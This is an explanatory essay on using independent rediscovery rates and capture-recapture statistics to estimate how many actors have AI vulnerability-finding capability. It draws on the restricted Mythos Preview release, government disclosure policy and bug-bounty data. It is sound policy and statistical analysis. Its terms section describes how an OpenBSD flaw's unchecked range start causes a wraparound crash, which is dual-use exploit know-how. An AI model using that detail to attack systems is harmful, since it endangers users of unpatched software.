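# Using independent rediscovery rates to estimate how widely a dangerous AI capability has spread

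## What repeated discovery might reveal about a hidden capability

Independent rediscovery happens when two parties find the same thing without learning of it from each other, as Darwin and Wallace did with natural selection. Smaller cases are more frequent in computer security, where two strangers may report the same mistake to a software company a few weeks apart. Such cases give some information about how many other people could have found the mistake. If only one person could find a certain kind of mistake, nobody else would rediscover it. Each rediscovery is therefore some evidence that the ability has spread, and frequent rediscoveries suggest that it has spread widely.

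AI models can now find software flaws that attackers can exploit, but not all the companies, criminals and states that have such models say so. By the same reasoning, if these groups keep finding flaws that others also find, the rate of overlap might give policymakers field evidence of how many groups have such models.

### Terms

A *vulnerability* is a mistake in software that an attacker can use to make it do something it should not, and an *exploit* is the input or program that the attacker uses to do this. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a vulnerability that remained for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. OpenBSD keeps a list of gaps, which are stretches of data that it has sent and the other computer has not yet acknowledged. When an acknowledgement arrives, the code checks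 that the end of the acknowledged range is plausible but does not check the start. An attacker can send a start value so far out of range that the 32-bit arithmetic wraps around, and the code then treats the value as lying both before the gap and after everything acknowledged so far, which should be impossible. The code deletes the only gap on the list, tries to attach a new one to the entry it has just deleted, and crashes the machine.

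A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about or have not yet fixed. The OpenBSD flaw was a zero-day from the late 1990s until Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, reported it and the maintainers patched it.

Suppose a student had written to OpenBSD's developers about the same crash a week after Anthropic did. Her message would be a *duplicate report*, meaning a report of a flaw that was already reported. It would also be a *rediscovery*, or collision, if she had found the flaw on her own, but not if a friend at Anthropic had told her about it.

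An *embargo* is an agreed period in which a reported flaw stays secret while the maintainers prepare a fix. Red Hat, a large Linux vendor, describes it as a strictly defined window in which only a small group of trusted parties knows about the flaw. For the flaws its model found, Anthropic promised to publish the details within 135 days of reporting them.

An *actor* is any person, group, company or state that could use a capability, such as a ransomware gang or a military intelligence service. A *finder* is an actor who searched for a given flaw and found it, whether or not they told anyone. A *capability* is an ability that an actor can use repeatedly, so one lucky result doesn't count. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the OpenBSD flaw, to look overnight for a way to run their own code on someone else's machine, and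 by morning they had a complete, working exploit. An actor who can repeatedly produce such exploits, for software of their choosing, has the capability at issue.

### From coincidences to a head count

Actors with a dangerous capability seldom announce it. An intelligence service that can break into a phone loses the use of the flaw once the manufacturer learns of it, and a criminal gang also has to avoid the police. AI companies keep some of their strongest models private too. But what these actors find can become public even if their capability stays secret.

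Something like this happened around the start of December 2026, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of national security systems to move faster to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The NSA cited discoveries by AI companies it did not name. OpenAI and Anthropic then said that their unreleased models had found the weaknesses, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). The security newsletter *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reported that the two companies' researchers worked separately, and that the companies are withholding their methods and the exact timing. Outsiders can conclude that at least two organisations have an ability that neither had put on sale. The two finds also make it more likely that a third organisation has it, perhaps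 in another country or inside a government, though no one could calculate how much more likely. The companies have not said which algorithms are affected, so outsiders cannot even check whether both teams found the same weakness.

Getting from coincidences to a number of capable actors takes several steps, and each rests on an assumption.

Suppose a software maintainer receives two reports of the same flaw. To count them as independent discoveries, the maintainer must assume that the later finder did not hear of the flaw from the earlier one, and that no common hint (a talk, a suspicious code change, the same scanning tool) led both to it.

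An analyst can use repeated discoveries to estimate how many people are searching for flaws. A second person is more likely to find the same flaw when more people are searching or when each is better at it, so the rediscovery rate reflects the number of searchers multiplied by each one's chance of success. To separate the two, the analyst needs a separate estimate of that chance, and usually has to assume that it is much the same for every flaw and every searcher. The analyst must also assume that finders who keep quiet resemble those who report, because only the reports are visible.

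The last step, from searchers to capable actors, assumes that everyone who could have found such flaws was looking for them in that software during that period. It also assumes that each finder is a separate actor, though two finders could be contractors working for the same ministry, and that finding a flaw is a sign of being able to do damage with it.

The core of this reasoning dates to at least 2017, when a reader called Evan sketched it in a comment on *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, a blog post by the security technologist Bruce Schneier (Schneier, 2017). Evan wrote that if discoveries are random and independent, the rediscovery rate can be used to calculate the discovery rate, and from that the total number of flaws. Evan was counting flaws, not people, and would not have trusted the method across dissimilar bodies of code. Another commenter objected that the data could cover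 only known rediscoveries, since a foreign intelligence agency may have found a flaw without revealing it.

### Who needs the number

Governments have faced the question longest. Most conduct offensive cyber operations, and the United States was among the earliest and most prolific to do so, partly by discovering and exploiting zero-days (Healey and Daniel, *After the Flood*, 2026). Keeping a flaw secret from the vendor lets the NSA use it to spy on an adversary, but also leaves it unpatched in American hospitals and banks. American officials consider secrecy safe when a flaw is "nobody but us" (NOBUS), meaning that no rival could find or use it because doing so takes skill, access or computing power that only the United States has.

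The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a security flaw to its vendor or restrict knowledge of it. Officials from several departments weigh the choice on an Equities Review Board. When the White House published the unclassified parts of the process's charter in 2017, it stressed that the participants include agencies whose job is protection, along with the Departments of State and Commerce. According to *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), the decision "hinges in part on" how likely someone else is to rediscover the flaw and use it maliciously. Secrecy does the public little harm if no adversary can find the flaw, but if a dozen can, it leaves the public exposed while the government keeps a tool that its adversaries may also have.

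"Nobody but us" is a claim about how many other actors have a capability, and AI can make it false without anyone in the government noticing. Anyone with a good model and a budget may now be able to find a flaw that once took a rare team of specialists. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, describes how government hackers may have fewer flaws to exploit as AI speeds up discovery. Healey and Daniel expect a flood of AI-found vulnerabilities and argue that the United States must change its process for retaining them.

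Software maintainers face a smaller version of the same decision each time they set an embargo, which protects users only while nobody outside the trusted group finds the flaw. Maintainers can take the time to test a fix properly if capable searchers are rare, but if they are common, each extra week gives one of them a chance to attack users who haven't been warned. AI has also added to the backlog of flaws waiting to be fixed. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws, more than 99% of which were still unpatched. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of some of its findings. A hash is a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal a document but can later prove that its owner had it on a given date. The company published them to hold itself to account, but they would also help anyone trying to work out who found a flaw first.

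### The restricted release of Mythos

AI developers need an estimate of how widely a capability has spread when they decide who may use a new model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes giving access for defensive work to eleven named outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model had by then found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's testers were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into components of an attack and join those into a complete one. In a test on flaws from the Firefox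 browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, whereas Anthropic's previous best model had produced two in several hundred attempts.

The restriction could give defenders a useful head start only while attackers lacked an equivalent model. Anthropic wrote that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate". SC Magazine UK reported that the company expects many other developers to have models of this class in six to twelve months.

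Critics replied that other models already had similar capabilities. Within two days of the announcement, the security company AISLE published a test of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, gave the faulty code to eight small or cheap models, most of them free to download. All eight found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a flagship result. Results on the OpenBSD flaw varied, with one model reconstructing the whole chain of errors and another describing the code as robust. Schneier, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, cited AISLE's work and saw "no reason to believe that Mythos Preview is unique". He noted that OpenAI had also held back a model, GPT-5.4-Cyber.

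AISLE sells a competing system, and its test was much easier than Mythos Preview's task. Fort gave the models only the relevant function, whereas Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. A follow-up prompted by a reader revealed a more serious problem. When Fort showed six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, three runs each, only one model recognised every time that the flaw was gone, and three reported a vulnerability every time. If a model flags the repaired code as readily as the broken code, its results don't show that it can tell them apart. Fort accepts that the experiments do not show open models discovering and exploiting the flaw from start to finish, but argues that a well-built system around the model can narrow the search and filter out false alarms.

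*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in writing exploits, but says the size of its advance in finding flaws is unclear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also put up to $100 million of model usage into the project, and older models might have found much the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving fast.

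None of this evidence directly shows whether anyone else was finding the same flaws at the time. Fort worked from flaws that Anthropic had already published, and Epoch AI's figures count flaws without showing how many people found each one. If people without access to Mythos Preview had been reporting the same flaws to maintainers before Anthropic released the details, their reports would have been far stronger evidence against the company's bet than any benchmark could be.

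### Three meanings of "spread"

Much of the argument over Mythos turned on the word "spread", which can refer to three different numbers.

One thing repeated discovery might reveal is how many people have access to a single capable model. Roughly 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview in April. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, which roughly quadrupled access without any other developer having to build anything. In October, Anthropic opened three tiers of access, with fewer blocks on security work, to professionals who qualify. If two partners report the same flaw, they may have run the same model over the same code, so their agreement is weak evidence about anyone outside the programme.

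Another quantity is the number of capable systems that different developers have built, which is what Schneier and Fort were disputing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured part of it in the summer of 2026, using models whose parameters anyone can download and run. The best of them, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI cautions that this does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made. SC Magazine UK lists further contenders, including a Chinese system called Tulongfeng, but the only support given here for its ability is that its maker's founder calls it "China's version of Mythos", which is not a test result. A downloadable model also affects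 the number of people with access. It adds only one system, but once it is released nobody can say how many people are using it or stop them from removing its safeguards.

Governments and maintainers most need to know how many actors are both able and willing to do harm. To be able, an actor needs a model that spots flaws, the means to turn a flaw into an exploit, and the money to pay for the search. Willingness doesn't depend on the model. The Glasswing partners, for example, have the ability and use it to repair their own software. Anthropic names China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored attacks. A hacking unit in any of them could acquire the ability by downloading a strong enough open model, without appearing in any company's customer records, and would have little reason to report what it found.

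## The mathematics of turning repeated finds into a count

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population they cannot fully count by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, then catching more and seeing how many are marked. By the early 1990s, software engineers were using this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many flaws their reviewers had missed. Estimating the number of people who find flaws, instead of the number of flaws, takes much the same arithmetic with the roles of finders and flaws swapped. It also requires one number that the repeated finds do not supply.

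### Two catches from a pond

The security researcher Dan Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, explained the method to security engineers with a pond of frogs. A biologist catches 41 frogs, puts bands on them and releases them. A week later she catches 62 frogs, and 6 of them have bands. If the banded frogs have mixed evenly with the rest, the banded share of the second catch (6 of 62) should be close to the banded share of the whole pond (41 of N, the unknown total). Setting the two equal gives

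N = 41 × 62 / 6 ≈ 424 frogs.

Ecologists call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. In general, the estimated population is N = n₁n₂/m, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches and m is the number of animals in both.

The biologist can also reach this estimate by working out what fraction of the frogs her net catches. The second catch included 6 of the 41 banded frogs, or about 15%. If the 62 frogs in that catch were the same fraction of the whole pond, the pond holds about 424. Without the bands, she would know the size of the catch but not what fraction of the pond it was.

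Six is a small number to rest this on. With five banded frogs in the second catch the estimate would have been 508, and with seven it would have been 363. Bad luck raises the answer by more than good luck lowers it, so the formula tends to run high in small samples, and with no banded frogs at all it divides by zero. Geer recommends a correction that the statistician Douglas Chapman published in 1951:

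N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1 = 42 × 63 / 7 − 1 = 377 frogs.

The usual variance formula for Chapman's estimate gives a standard deviation of about 115 here, so a 95% interval is roughly 150 to 600 frogs. The biologist has learned that the pond holds hundreds of frogs rather than thousands, which may be all she needs to know.

Geer lists the conditions for this to work. Catching and banding a frog must not change how it behaves. The banded frogs must mix completely with the others, and every frog must be equally easy to catch. Each catch must be quick, and the population must not change between catches. Software routinely breaks several of these conditions. Patches remove flaws between searches, and other people who hear about a flaw start looking in the same place.

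The biologist must also recognise a band. For software, this means deciding whether two reports describe the same flaw, and mistakes can badly distort the estimate. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture-recapture to estimate the number of AI agent actions that none of three incomplete logs had recorded, while a separate program kept the true count. When Theodoro matched log entries by an exact identifier, about 95% of the 95% intervals contained the true count, as they should. Matching entries by what they described lowered the figure to 89% for agents doing office work and to 40% for agents running computer infrastructure, because entries for different actions with the same effect looked like one action. The output showed no sign of the failure. A software maintainer can likewise mistake similar crash reports for reports of the same flaw, and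 each such mistake adds a false rediscovery to the count.

### Removal, and things seen once or twice

Vendors usually fix a flaw soon after they hear of it, which leaves later searchers nothing to recapture. Biologists who remove the animals they catch have the same difficulty, and they use the decline in the catch instead. Geer's example is a hunt that takes 78 frogs out of the pond, followed by an equally long hunt that takes 57. If each hunt catches the same fraction p of the frogs still there, then the first catch is pN, the second is p(N − 78), and their ratio, 57/78, equals 1 − p. So p is about 27%, and

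N = 78² / (78 − 57) ≈ 290 frogs on the first day.

In *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, Aggarwal and Singh apply this method to AI tools. Both are executives at HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws. They imagine two teams that search the same product in turn and find 80 flaws and then 60, which implies that the product started with 320. Then they imagine an AI system that finds 800 on one pass and 720 on the next, which implies 8,000. They conclude that software always had many flaws and that older methods found only a small fraction of them.

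That may be right, but the numbers are hypothetical and the formula is very sensitive to them. Even if the stock were 8,000 flaws and each pass caught a tenth of the flaws that remained, chance alone would typically move the difference between the two catches by about 40 in either direction. A difference of 120 instead of 80 gives an estimate of 5,300 flaws, and a difference of 40 gives 16,000. The method also requires two equally strong searches. If the second team is worse at finding flaws, its catch will be smaller and the estimate will be too low.

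Where many people search and nobody removes anything, a bound that the statistician Anne Chao worked out in the 1980s is more useful. It needs only Q₁, the number of things that exactly one search turned up, and Q₂, the number that exactly two did. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, give the number of things still unfound after T searches as at least

(T − 1)/T × Q₁² / (2Q₂).

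Suppose ten teams search one program, 80 flaws each appear on only one team's list, and 15 appear on exactly two lists. The formula gives 0.9 × 6,400 / 30 = 192 unfound flaws.

Chao and Colwell trace the reasoning to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking. The ten teams each found an average of eight flaws that no other team found, 80 in all, so an eleventh team should find about eight new ones. From the 15 flaws on two lists, an analyst can estimate that each of the 80 flaws on only one list had about a 4% chance of turning up in any given search (2 × 15 divided by 9 × 80). If the unfound flaws were just as easy to find, there would have to be 192 of them for another search to turn up eight. They are probably harder to find, since ten teams missed them, so the true number is probably larger.

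The bound is a good estimate when the unfound flaws are about as hard to find as the flaws found once. Differences in difficulty among the easy flaws don't matter, because those flaws appear on many lists and affect neither Q₁ nor Q₂.

### From frogs to software defects

Engineers at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, reviewed software designs before anyone wrote the code. According to Geer, each reviewer had been required to find between a minimum and a maximum number of faults per page. Vander Wiel and Votta (1993), in *Assessing software designs using capture-recapture methods*, looked at a replacement for this quota. Reviewers prepare separately, so their lists of faults are like separate catches, and the overlap between the lists should show how many faults everyone missed.

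But some reviewers are more skilled than others, and some faults are harder to find. Vander Wiel and Votta could not control these differences in real reviews, or hold enough real reviews to get a statistical answer, so they simulated them. They compared a maximum likelihood estimate, which is the total that makes the observed pattern of finds most probable, with a jackknife estimate, which corrects the raw count using how much it changes when one reviewer's list is left out. Maximum likelihood worked satisfactorily if they first sorted the faults into a few groups of similar ones. Without the sorting it could do badly, though it still generally did better than the jackknife.

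When faults are sorted into groups, each group must be big enough that two or more reviewers find some of the same faults in it. With security flaws, the group of greatest interest, the hard and dangerous ones, may have no overlap and therefore no estimate. The method also needs enough reviewers. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* compared several models on data from real inspections and found none accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With so few, their estimates left out a substantial share of the defects.

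Geer wanted to use these methods to settle an argument about patching. Fixing one of six flaws in a program removes a sixth of the problem, but fixing one of six thousand makes no measurable difference. He proposed hiring three or more firms to independently attack the same product or examine its code, then comparing the flaws they found. He also suggested treating a product's patch history as a removal experiment. A steady flow of patches over many years would suggest that the product has too many flaws for patching to reduce their number noticeably. In 2015 he knew of nobody who had applied capture-recapture to zero-days. He expected the wide range of skill among the people who look for them to cause problems, and added that "the most skilled ones are not talking".

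Security researchers have since begun to apply the idea to AI tools. Theodoro cites a 2026 preprint by Daishiro Hirashima in which a language model audits a web application several times, looking for different kinds of problems each time. Hirashima treats each audit as a catch and estimates how much the audits together have missed.

### Counting finders instead of flaws

All of these people wanted to count flaws, as did the commenter on Schneier's blog who proposed working backwards from the rediscovery rate. A table can show how counting finders differs. It has a row for each flaw in a program, a column for each person searching it, and a tick wherever a person found a flaw. At Bell Labs the columns were known, because the managers had chosen the reviewers, and the problem was to estimate how many rows had no ticks. An analyst who wants to know how far a capability has spread must instead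 estimate the number of columns.

In the pond analogy, an unknown number of strangers have been banding frogs. A visitor cannot see the strangers, but can catch frogs and count the bands on each one. If many frogs have two or three bands, the strangers have done a lot of banding, but the visitor may not be able to tell whether there were a few strangers with good nets or many with bad ones.

Let K be the number of people searching, and let p be the chance that any one of them finds a given flaw within some period, such as a year. Suppose for now that p is the same for every person and every flaw, and that nobody's search affects anyone else's. (Unequal flaws and linked searchers both distort the results.) On average a flaw then has λ = Kp finders. When K is large and p is small, the number of finders closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how often rare, independent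 events occur. The chance that exactly k people find the flaw is

e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

So the chance that nobody finds it is e^(−λ), the chance that exactly one person does is λe^(−λ), and the chance that at least one person does is 1 − e^(−λ). A flaw that nobody has found is in no database, so the rediscovery rate r has to be a share of the found flaws only. It is one minus the share of found flaws that have a single finder:

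r = 1 − λe^(−λ) / (1 − e^(−λ)) = 1 − λ / (e^λ − 1).

When λ is small, r is about λ/2. For example, if flaws have an average of 0.1 finders each, about 5% of the found flaws have two or more finders.

Now suppose that a third of the found flaws in some program have more than one finder. No simple formula turns r back into λ, but trial and error gives λ ≈ 0.76. If the program contains 1,000 flaws, the model predicts this pattern:

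| People who found the flaw | Number of flaws | Total finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 466 | 0 |
| 1 | 356 | 356 |
| 2 | 136 | 272 |
| 3 | 34 | 102 |
| 4 | 7 | 28 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| All | 1,000 | 763 |

At least one person found 534 of the flaws, and more than one person found 178 of those, which is a third.

The number of searchers is λ divided by p, the chance that each searcher finds a given flaw. If p is 5%, there are about 15 searchers, and if p is 0.5%, there are about 150. Both cases produce nearly the same pattern of repeated finds. These figures use the Poisson approximation; the exact calculation for the 5% case gives just under 16.

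An analyst can estimate the number of unfound flaws from the same data, but not the number of searchers. Chao's formula works very well on the table. With 356 flaws found once, 136 found twice, and a factor (T − 1)/T close to one, it gives 356² / 272 ≈ 466 unfound flaws, the correct number. *Convergence of Chao unseen species estimator* gives a short proof for Poisson counts. If flaw i has λᵢ finders on average, its chances of having none, one and two finders are e^(−λᵢ), λᵢe^(−λᵢ) and λᵢ²e^(−λᵢ)/2. Summing each of these chances over all the flaws gives three totals. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the total for none multiplied by the total for two is at least half the square of the total for one. The two sides are equal if every flaw has the same λᵢ, as in the table. All of these quantities depend on K and p only through their product, so an analyst has to separate the two to find K, but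 not to find how many flaws remain.

### Measuring the chance of a find

When each member of a hidden group shows up with a known probability, the natural estimate of the group's size is the average number that show up divided by that probability. *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set* (2018) gives this estimate in its review of such problems. Here the hidden group is the searchers, and a searcher shows up by finding a given flaw, so the estimate is λ/p. According to the review, estimates can be unstable or even negative when p is unknown.

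In principle, the repeated finds contain a little information about p. The variance of the number of finders per flaw is λ(1 − p), slightly less than the average, λ. In the example, the variance is 95% of the average with 15 searchers and 99.5% with 150. An analyst who could measure the variance precisely enough, and could somehow include the flaws that nobody found, could calculate K as λ² / (λ − variance). But if some flaws are a bit easier to find than others, the variance grows and can easily exceed the average, in which case the formula gives a negative number of searchers.

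Schneider, Schmidt-Hieber and colleagues (2018), in *Posterior consistency for n in the binomial (n, p) problem*, met the same difficulty when they counted fluorescent molecules that light up at random under a microscope. They show that the number of molecules and the chance of lighting up become indistinguishable as the number grows and the chance shrinks with their product fixed. They prove that the data can still reveal the exact number if the observations increase fast enough, but a simulation study they cite suggests that this means growing at least as fast as the fourth power of the number. For software, counting twice as many searchers would then take at least sixteen times as many flaws, and few programs have that many known flaws. From decades of attempts at the problem, they conclude that good estimates seem to need further information about the two unknowns.

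There must be at least as many searchers as there are finders of any single flaw. Schneider and colleagues warn that even the highest finder count falls far short of the true number of searchers when p, each searcher's chance of finding a given flaw, is small. If 20 searchers each have a one in ten chance of finding a given flaw, only about seven flaws in a million will have ten or more finders.

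The analyst therefore needs to measure p some other way. One option is to give a searcher of known ability code with known flaws and see what share they find. Another is the method the biologist used on her net. If one company lists 41 flaws and a second company, searching on its own, found 6 of them, the second company's p is about 15%. Both methods measure only searchers who are willing to take part. A criminal group or an intelligence service may have a better model, a bigger budget or more patience, and its p could easily be several times higher or lower.

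Knowing who made each find would also help. In the example, 15 searchers would have about 50 finds each and 150 searchers would have about five each, so an analyst with a name on every find could count the names. But some people report under several pseudonyms, some companies report for many teams, and some finders never report anything. Searchers whose finds never come to light add nothing to the observed r, so the estimate would leave them out even if p were known exactly.

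Uncertainty about p can matter much more than sampling error. Suppose an analyst has only 100 found flaws, a third of them with more than one finder. Sampling error alone then puts r between about 24% and 43%, and λ between about 0.53 and 1.02. If p is exactly 5%, there are between about 11 and 20 searchers, which is a usable range. If p could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%, the range is about 11 to 200. Collecting more reports would narrow the first range but barely change the second, so effort is usually better spent on measuring p.

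The same problem affects comparisons over time. Suppose the rediscovery rate for some product rises from 18% to 33% in a year, which in the model means that λ has doubled. Twice as many people may be searching, or the same people may have switched to an AI model that is twice as likely to find each flaw. The cause matters little to a maintainer setting an embargo, because other people will find the flaws equally fast either way, but a government trying to work out how many rivals have a capability needs to know which it was. If AI tools improve while the analyst keeps using last year's value of p, the estimate of K will rise even if nobody new has started searching.

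Searchers don't all have the same p, so λ is the sum of their individual chances, and K becomes the number of equal searchers who would produce the same λ. For example, ten strong searchers with a 5% chance each and 52 weak ones with a 0.5% chance each also give a λ of 0.76. An analyst who assumed 5% for everyone would report 15 searchers when there were 62. But if only the ten strong searchers count as having the dangerous capability, 15 is too high.

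### The risk to a single finder

The rediscovery rate describes flaws. An agency that has just found a flaw and is deciding whether to keep it secret wants to know something slightly different, which is the chance that somebody else finds this particular flaw too. There are K − 1 other searchers, each with chance p, so when K is large the number of other finders is again roughly Poisson with average λ. The chance that there is at least one is

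1 − e^(−λ).

At λ = 0.76 this is 53%, even though only a third of the found flaws have more than one finder.

Both figures come from the table above. Of the 534 flaws found, 178 have more than one finder, which gives a rediscovery rate of 33%. The chance that a person who has just found a flaw shares it with another finder is higher, at 53%, because 407 of the 763 finds are of flaws with more than one finder. The two figures differ because a flaw with five finders counts once towards the rediscovery rate but five times among the finds.

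Statisticians call this effect size bias. *Size bias for one and all* (Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman, 2013) begins with its best-known case, a person who arrives at a bus stop at a random moment. Buses may come every ten minutes on average, but long gaps take up more of the day than short ones, so the person is likely to have arrived during a long gap. Similarly, a flaw that someone has found is more likely to be one that many people find.

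Their paper contains two results that apply directly. First, size-biasing a Poisson count gives an ordinary Poisson count with the same average, plus one. The added one is the finder and the rest are rivals, so the finder's chance of having at least one rival is 1 − e^(−λ). Second, for any non-negative count, Poisson or not, the size-biased version tends to be at least as large as the version that only leaves out the zeros. An average finder's risk of having a rival is therefore never lower than the rediscovery rate for the same set of finds, even if some flaws are much easier to find than others.

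The gap is proportionally widest when rediscovery is rare:

| Average finders per flaw (λ) | Rediscovery rate (r) | Chance that a finder has company | Searchers if p = 5% | Searchers if p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 10% | 2 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 39% | 10 | 100 |
| 0.76 | 33% | 53% | 15 | 150 |
| 1 | 42% | 63% | 20 | 200 |
| 2 | 69% | 86% | 40 | 400 |
| 3 | 84% | 95% | 60 | 600 |
| 5 | 97% | 99% | 100 | 1,000 |

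(The top of the fourth column is only a rough guide, since the Poisson approximation needs more than a handful of searchers.)

When rediscovery is rare, the finder's risk is about twice the rediscovery rate, because nearly every shared flaw has exactly two finders. An official who reads a rediscovery rate of 5% as a 5% chance that someone else has the agency's flaw underestimates that chance by about half. When rediscovery is common, both rates approach 100% and no longer help estimate the number of searchers. Going from 60 searchers to 100 raises r only from 84% to 97%, and a few wrongly matched reports could hide that difference or create a false one.

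All of these rates depend on the length of the period. If λ is 0.76 for a full year and people search at a steady pace, it is about 0.19 for a 90-day embargo. The chance that somebody else finds a given flaw during the embargo is then about 17%, compared with 53% over the full year. The 17% does not count anyone who found the flaw before the embargo began.

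## How often people found the same flaw before AI tools

Rediscovery was common enough before AI tools that a few overlapping finds today would be weak evidence that a dangerous AI capability has spread. Researchers measured the rediscovery rate several times between 2005 and 2023, and their estimates ranged from under 1% to about 22%. Much of that range comes from differences in what they counted and for how long.

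### The argument that rediscovery is rare

In 2004 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned whether reporting flaws does any good. A patch protects the people who install it, but it also tells attackers about the flaw, and many people patch slowly. Let p_r be the chance that a criminal finds the flaw if its first finder keeps quiet. Let C_pub be the cost of the attacks that follow once a flaw is public, and C_priv the extra cost of attacks while only criminals know about it. Reporting the flaw lowers the expected cost only if

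p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If secret attacks would do half as much damage as public ones, p_r has to be above two thirds.

Rescorla could not measure p_r directly, so he inferred it from how quickly people were using up the supply of undiscovered flaws. He assumed that each remaining flaw was equally likely to be found next. The chance that someone rediscovers a given flaw is then no higher than the share of all flaws that people find during the software's life. If that share is large, the rate of discovery should fall as a program ages. Rescorla checked four operating systems in a public database and saw no clear decline in any of them. He then pooled 1,391 flaws by age, in a way that exaggerated any decline, and got a half-life of about two and a half years. The data were also consistent with no decline, which would mean that the supply was practically endless and p_r was close to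 zero.

A half-life of two and a half years means that each flaw has about a 24% chance of discovery per year. Rescorla's data were therefore consistent with any yearly rate from almost zero to 24%, a range that includes most of the later measurements. He conceded that zero was unrealistic, since people do occasionally rediscover flaws. He suspected that some flaws are obvious and that a large number of others are rarely found.

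Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, looked for cases of independent rediscovery in Microsoft's security bulletins, which sometimes credit more than one person for the same flaw. Ozment read published accounts by the finders or contacted the finders by email to check that they had worked separately. From 2002 to 2004, Microsoft credited somebody for 182 flaws, and Ozment confirmed independent discoveries for 14 of them, or 7.69%. Another 106 flaws had no credit, presumably because Microsoft found them itself or because someone had already announced them. Including them would lower the rate to 4.9%.

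Ozment thought 7.69% was probably too low. A second finder could appear in the bulletins only if they reported the flaw to Microsoft before the patch came out, which usually took less than three months, and Microsoft may not have credited everyone. In the five cases where he could date both reports, the gap between them ranged from about a week to more than two years.

Fourteen cases are enough to show that rediscovery is not negligible, but they don't settle Rescorla's policy question. If the probability of rediscovery (p_r) is 7.69%, secret attacks would have to do twelve times as much damage as public ones for reporting flaws to be worthwhile. But the 7.69% covers only the months Microsoft needed to produce a patch, and p_r would be higher over a flaw's whole life.

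### Counting duplicate reports

Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws, later supplied much more data, because vendors keep lists of reports and mark duplicates. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) mainly studied whether bounties are cheaper than hiring security staff, but they also calculated an average rediscovery rate of 4.6% for Google's Chrome browser and had anecdotal evidence of a similar rate for Firefox.

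In July 2017 Herr and colleagues published much higher figures. Of the more than 4,300 flaws they studied, between 15% and 20% were discovered independently at least twice within a year. They combined this rate with an estimate of how many flaws the NSA was holding, and suggested that other people's rediscovery of those flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year.

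Readers who checked the public data objected within days. Many of the Chrome duplicates came from ClusterFuzz, Google's automatic testing system, which feeds random data to the browser and reports crashes. It had often filed several reports of the same flaw. The original data gave Chrome a rediscovery rate of nearly 14%, but one critic counted only the duplicates with a number in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities and got 1.3%. Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted in *What You See Is What You Get* that they had trusted the "duplicate" label too much and should not have applied their rates to the NSA's stock of vulnerabilities. Their first recount put Chrome's rate between 6% and 9%.

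For the paper's revision that October, Herr and colleagues checked the Chrome duplicates by hand. They kept only serious flaws that two different parties had found in the version of Chrome ordinary people use. They counted flaws found by both ClusterFuzz and an outsider, because Google uses ClusterFuzz to look for flaws.

| Software | Period | Serious flaws | With more than one finder | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
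| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

The rate for all four together was 12.7%. The estimates for Chrome published within about three months included 14%, 1.3%, 6–9% and 10.8%, all from the same bug tracker.

The low figure for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, may reflect its record-keeping more than how often people rediscovered its flaws. A Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found Heartbleed, the library's most famous flaw, within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so Heartbleed is not one of the two cases in the table.

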